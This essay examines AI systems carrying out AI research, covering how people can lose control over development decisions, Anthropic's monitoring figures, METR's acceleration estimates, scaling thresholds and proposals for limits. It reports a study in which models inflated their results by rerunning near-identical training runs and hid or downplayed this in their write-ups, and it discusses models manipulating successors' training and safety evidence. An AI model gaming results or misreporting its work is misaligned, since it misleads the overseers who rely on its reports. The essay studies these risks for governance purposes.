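This prevents the agent from loosening its own standards, but it creates two problems. Each added test can only shrink the set of versions that pass, so eventually no version may pass, and the rule for that situation becomes more important. The people in charge may also want to permit something they used to forbid, so they need a way, unavailable to the agent, to remove the outdated test.

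The survey proposes that each change pass several layers of tests before it takes effect. These check whether the program works, stays within its permissions for using tools, and copes with random disturbances. The survey compares a self-improving agent to untrusted code that runs in a protected environment. This approach doesn't rely on the model's original good behaviour lasting through every change, which fits what Shao and colleagues found about refusals.

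The survey also recommends testing new behaviour in the scaffold before training it into the model, because people can quickly restore an old prompt, whereas a fault in the weights is hard to trace. Training may also remove rare but important behaviours, such as recovering from an unusual error, so the survey calls for new adversarial tests after every change to the weights.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, the language model only proposed changes, and a separate program tested and selected them. Unsafe versions still ran, because the program relied on old test results or had no safe fallback when every version failed. Besides keeping testing and selection separate from the model, whoever controls which versions are accepted has to retest stored versions when conditions change and decide beforehand what will run if none passes.

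## Control over AI research that AI systems carry out themselves

An AI company's development process becomes a self-optimising system once the company's current models help build the next ones. Models write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, and people decide which results to use. If the improved models then carry out the next round of this work, the process is recursive self-improvement.

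In the earlier formula, θ now covers the model's weights, the training code and the company's research methods. *U* is the whole process of research and training, and φ is whatever people at the company still decide for themselves. They can lose each of these decisions without formally handing it over:

| What people set | How the decision can slip away |
|---|---|
| Computing budget | AI systems rank the projects, and managers fund the top of the list |
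| Research goals | People choose only among ideas that AI systems proposed |
| Training objectives | People write the principles, but AI systems write the exercises and grade the answers |
| Evaluations | AI systems design the tests, run them and summarise the results |
| Release | Staff rely on a safety assessment that an AI system mostly wrote |
| Whether to continue | Nobody decides, because no date or event calls for a decision |

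Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that models used heavily inside AI companies may be able to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

Even without manipulation, people would have less time for each decision. The Decoder reports that in one of three futures Anthropic has described, people keep "directional control" while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people could do without AI, and could personally decide only the most general questions.

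### What Anthropic counts

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. By the third quarter the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September.

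More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, since researchers also choose questions and interpret results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although some of his colleagues disagree. A common economic formula shows how such an estimate works:

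research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If *a* is a third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But if AI systems use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Kwa's estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

Anthropic's broader measure covers research and development as a whole. It published the results in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

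1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

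In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

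Claude models both investigated and graded Claude's contribution, so a shared tendency to overrate it would distort the result. The method may also miss decisions that staff make in conversation and never write down. How much control people keep also depends on which tasks make up the 26%. A company whose AI leads 60% of routine programming may have kept more control than one whose AI leads 10% of the work, if that 10% includes the choice of training objectives.

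In August, a monitoring system that checks the actions of Anthropic's agents before they happen blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. At 15 minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 600 full-time staff. These figures leave out the checks that engineers make on work they have asked for. Anthropic also can't tell from them how many dangerous actions the monitors missed, unless it plants known violations as a test.

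### How much faster the models are improving

METR looked at results instead of tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

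The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises the assessment.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
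| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

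The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks. It provides little evidence of whether a model chooses good research questions. METR also saw other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

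The assessment also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had planned to check how the company divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic had published its own figures for one week in July, but cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training, so safety's share of the total doesn't measure the company's overall effort. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

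If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is easiest to follow with an example that Anthropic uses in its policy, in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year:

1. Together they make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Twice the normal progress means two such steps in a year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.
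2. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 81/3 = 27. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.
3. Better algorithms come from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

Cotra's range at this point is 4 to 9 times. She raises it to roughly 10 because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, but this only weakly supports her estimate. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The estimate also depends heavily on the third step. If labour mattered more than computing power for experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

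### Research without a human scientist

A company can double its pace with models that can't do research alone, as long as people supply the ideas and check the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested two models without that help. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to improve a model after its initial training. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

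On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training considerably. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and removed improvements that didn't count, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs usually beats the average even if the method is useless. With ten runs and a typical variation of one point, the best run will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

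A company that accepted such write-ups without checking them would build useless methods into its next model. Owen and Bye caught the problem because they examined every result, but checking takes much of the time automation was meant to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original. The test compares AI with only one human discovery, presumably published because it worked, so a typical human project might also have fallen short of it. Owen and Bye expect rapid progress and plan to repeat the test.

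METR found a similar weakness in November, when it extended its measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly, however, on tasks that a computer can check. If this gap lasts, people will have a practical reason to keep designing evaluations themselves, but the gap may close once developers find a way to train models on such work.

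### Where assistance ends and recursive self-improvement begins

Some companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to better models, while others reserve it for AI that works on improving models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the weaker kind has gone on for years, since programmers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, was referring to the stronger kind when he called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". They could agree about what Anthropic does today and still disagree about whether to call it recursive self-improvement.

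The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has started a project to draw this line. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is useful because the same model can be part of very different arrangements. Here are three invented ones:

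| Arrangement | What happens overnight | What has to happen before the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The model writes code that an engineer requested | The engineer reads the code and decides what to try next |
| Research team | The model proposes 50 experiments, runs them and ranks the results | A scientist chooses which results go into the next training run |
| Closed loop | The model chooses the best result and trains a successor, which takes over its work | Nothing, unless somebody objects |

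The research team may do far more of the work than the assistant, but in both cases the process waits for a person to make a decision. In the closed loop, a round can finish without one. OpenAI's halt system could stop such a loop within 35 seconds, but only after someone had noticed a reason to stop it.

A company can move from one arrangement to the next gradually. If the scientist approves the model's first choice every morning for a year, the research team already works much like a closed loop, and removing the approval would change little. A useful indicator of this shift would be how often people reject or change the model's proposals, together with a test of whether they notice planted mistakes. AI's share of tasks wouldn't reveal it.

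Outsiders have little of this information, and almost all the evidence they have comes from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to determine where automated research is heading, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### When a company crosses its own threshold

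Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for AI-led research. The company will consider its models to have crossed it in either of two cases:

- **Substitution:** models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

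The normal rate means both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but said it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met that threshold. METR's central estimate supports her, especially since the definition requires only that AI's role be plausible. But that estimate is 1.9, slightly less than 2, and some ways of analysing the same data give a far lower figure.

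Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so the quality of its evidence matters. In its May review, METR found the February risk report inadequate on this subject. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, because other evidence had appeared since.

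For a model beyond the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
- keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems
- assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- test its safeguards until its own staff find more weaknesses than outsiders do in its bug bounty programme
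- publish risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

All of these can happen while development continues. Some come from a separate roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not "hard commitments".

The policy also recommends stricter conditions for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover models with dangerous goals and malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Because AI systems may by then produce much of the safety analysis, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic promises to follow these recommendations only when it can be confident that its relevant competitors do the same.

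GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In a major change on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer contains a unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) announced the change as an update based on more than two years' experience.

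Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is right only if a company that keeps developing AI reduces the risk from other developers by more than its own models add. Suppose its models add 2 points to some measure of total risk, while other developers add 10. If its safety research reduces the others' 10 to 9, the total is 11 if it continues and 10 if it stops, so it should stop. If the research reduces the 10 to 7, the total is 9 if it continues, so stopping would increase the risk. Nobody can measure these numbers well, and a company with products to sell has a strong interest in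 believing that its research has the larger effect.

If every developer accepts the argument, no developer's threshold will require it to stop. People inside each company could still pause research, as OpenAI did in 2026, but their own policy would give them a reason not to for as long as competitors carried on.

### Proposals for limits

Several groups therefore want limits that bind more than one company. In September 2026, a group of national leaders issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", calling for a new international institution to govern AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the statement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted faster action. He supported a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.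 He also opposed giving the companies any protection from lawsuits.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called recursive self-improvement "a dangerous tipping point" and urged countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). A principle this broad would be easy to sign, but to enforce it, governments would have to decide whether an arrangement like the research team's, described above, already breaks it.

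The case for acting early is strongest if progress compounds. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion and cites METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet visible, although Anthropic had redacted the supporting analysis. A government that waited for clear proof might then have only months to write a law, agree it with other countries and build a way to check compliance.

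Limits that several countries accept also need verification. Brakel proposes investment in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Governments as well as managers could then exert control through the computing budget, because a lab has to obtain more chips to run more experiments. But algorithms that need less computing power would weaken the limit, and AI systems that do research would be looking for such algorithms, among other tasks.

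Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The proposal resembles the change plans for medical devices, except that competitors would have to agree on what to measure.

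Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and perplexity shows how well it predicted the words that really came next:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to those words. If a model gave four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

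Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the first objection. Its programming score rose even though its underlying model was frozen, so the model's perplexity on any text stayed the same.

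Kaplan's last objection raises a problem for any single measure. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its model better at long tasks, since this needn't improve its prediction of ordinary text. The limit would then steer research towards abilities it doesn't measure. Using several measures would make the limit harder to get round, but competitors would find it harder to agree on them.

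Anthropic favours coordination too. In June it called for a mechanism that would let the world slow or temporarily pause frontier development and verify that everyone complied, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. This objection to acting alone is much weaker if competitors stop at the same time and can prove it. Executives at AI companies expect self-improving AI to bring advances in science and medicine, and even a joint limit would delay any that depended on stronger models.

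Other researchers doubt that the process will run away at all. Thickstun says that earlier attempts to have models improve other models brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that even if agents gain the creativity and judgement they lack, other obstacles may slow progress, such as limited computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments. Some obstacles may not be visible yet because something else slows research first. This could explain why METR saw none, but it also makes the prediction hard to test. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no sign of one so far.

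Human review is the bottleneck most relevant to control, and it already exists at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If an engineer needs eight hours to write a change and a colleague needs two to review it, the job takes ten hours. Even if Claude wrote the change instantly, the review would still take two hours, so the job could be done at most five times as fast.

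As long as human review stays in place, people set the pace and see every change. But with each improvement in the model, the review takes up a larger share of the time, from a fifth at first to two-thirds and eventually nearly all of it, so the company can gain more and more by letting AI do the reviewing as well. The review will therefore keep people in charge only if the company, or someone with authority over it, decides to keep it when competitors have removed theirs.
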